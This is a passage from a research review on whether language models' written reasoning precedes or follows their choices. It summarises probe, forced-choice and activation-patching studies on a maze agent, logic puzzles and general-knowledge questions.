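In the tool-call study, the probe predicted the same choice before the reasoning as at the end of it more than 80% of the time. So the reasoning may have reversed the model's initial leaning in up to about a fifth of cases, though some of these apparent reversals are probably errors by the probe.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that reversals were much more common in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*. They had gpt-oss-20b move through a small maze to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. At many points in its reasoning, they interrupted the model and forced it to choose one of four directions. In the first tenth of the reasoning, the direction it eventually took had an average probability of only 0.35, compared with 0.25 by chance. The model's preferred direction changed 6.0 times on average before it settled,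 typically about halfway through the reasoning.

Even so, in all but a handful of the 753 decisions with an explicit statement, the preference settled before the model stated it, by a median of 523 tokens. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) also finds that reasoning models settle on an answer well before they stop reasoning, often in a single step, and that further reasoning leaves the answer's probability unchanged. Much of the later reasoning in both studies therefore comes after the choice, although the earlier reasoning may have helped to make it. However, a forced choice shows what the model would choose if interrupted, and the model might make that choice only when it has to respond.

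A settled preference could still change. Okcu and colleagues added a sentence to the reasoning claiming that the second-ranked direction was correct. The model always switched to that direction when its eventual choice had a probability below 0.7, and switched in 62.5% of cases when the probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the preference in only 9.6% of cases. This pattern fits the fourth test, since larger leads were harder to overturn. However, much of the relationship disappeared once the researchers accounted for how far the reasoning had progressed. The added sentence gave no reason for switching, so the experiment didn't test how the model handles a new reason.

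It is unclear what caused the model's own reversals. Okcu and colleagues separately asked it about its surroundings, such as whether a wall blocked the way. The model changed its preferred direction 682 times, but its answers changed between right and wrong in only 14 of those cases. Most reversals therefore didn't come from correcting a mistake about the maze.

Steering the activations of the last 12 reasoning tokens in a chosen direction worked in 3.6% of cases, no more often than steering with a random vector. Replacing all the activations at those tokens with activations from another decision worked in at most 20.8% of cases. The model may be drawing on earlier text in its reasoning.

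### Candidates that appear in the reasoning

A model that writes about several candidates may not be choosing between them at that moment. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) gave Qwen3.5-4B synthetic logic puzzles and probed its activations just before it first named a wrong candidate. One probe predicted the candidate the model was about to name with 96.6% accuracy, against a baseline of 23.4%. Another predicted the final answer with 22.1% accuracy, barely above its baseline of 18.6%.

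In an exploratory experiment, researchers replaced the activations before one candidate's name with activations from before another candidate's name. The model then named the other candidate in 70% of cases, but its final answer changed in only 0.5%, compared with 0.3% without intervention. For these puzzles, the candidate the model mentioned next seems to have had little effect on which one it finally chose.

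The result reversed for Qwen3-8B on general knowledge questions. The probe for the final answer beat its baseline by 63 percentage points, while the probe for the next option beat its own by only 23. The final answer could be decoded even before the reasoning mentioned any option by letter. On questions the model got wrong, the final-answer probe predicted the model's answer 80% of the time and the correct one 12%. The two experiments differ in model, task and type of probe, so the reason for the reversal is unknown. But the puzzles show that a probe placed in the middle of written reasoning can detect the next word instead of a decision.

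### Comparison before the first written word

A choice that is fixed before the written reasoning starts could still result from a comparison, because the network has to compute it somehow. Mendi and Bent's fine-tuned assistant reads a conversation and decides whether to speak without writing anything first. Its activations predict that decision far better than the text-only classifier does, so the forward pass evidently computes something that the classifier does not. The assistant could be weighing reasons to speak against reasons to stay silent, or responding to a cue that the classifier missed.

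*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) found that, in the models it studied, the probability of the answer was close to chance in early layers, rose through the middle of the network and often jumped near the end. Removing the answer's direction from the activations affected whether the answer was correct in up to 23% to 55% of cases, depending on the model and task. The layers before the jump are a natural place to search for a rival answer, but the rise in one answer's probability doesn't show that there was a rival.

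The probes for early choices also can't show whether the model compares its options, because they put both options on one scale, as the probes for refusals and conflicting instructions do. To test for a comparison, researchers could separately vary how well the available tool fits a request and how well the model could answer without it. If the early signal responded only to the tool's fit, the model would resemble the harm detector in the first section, which doesn't respond to the benefit of answering.

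The early probes may also be detecting a reason rather than a choice. When Cox and colleagues applied the unembedding matrix to their directions for anachronisms, the top words included general concepts such as "impossible". They conclude that the model probably represents a judgement of this kind, which leads to its answer, rather than separately representing "my answer is no". If so, the model has a reason before it has an answer, even if its later written reasoning plays no part in the choice.
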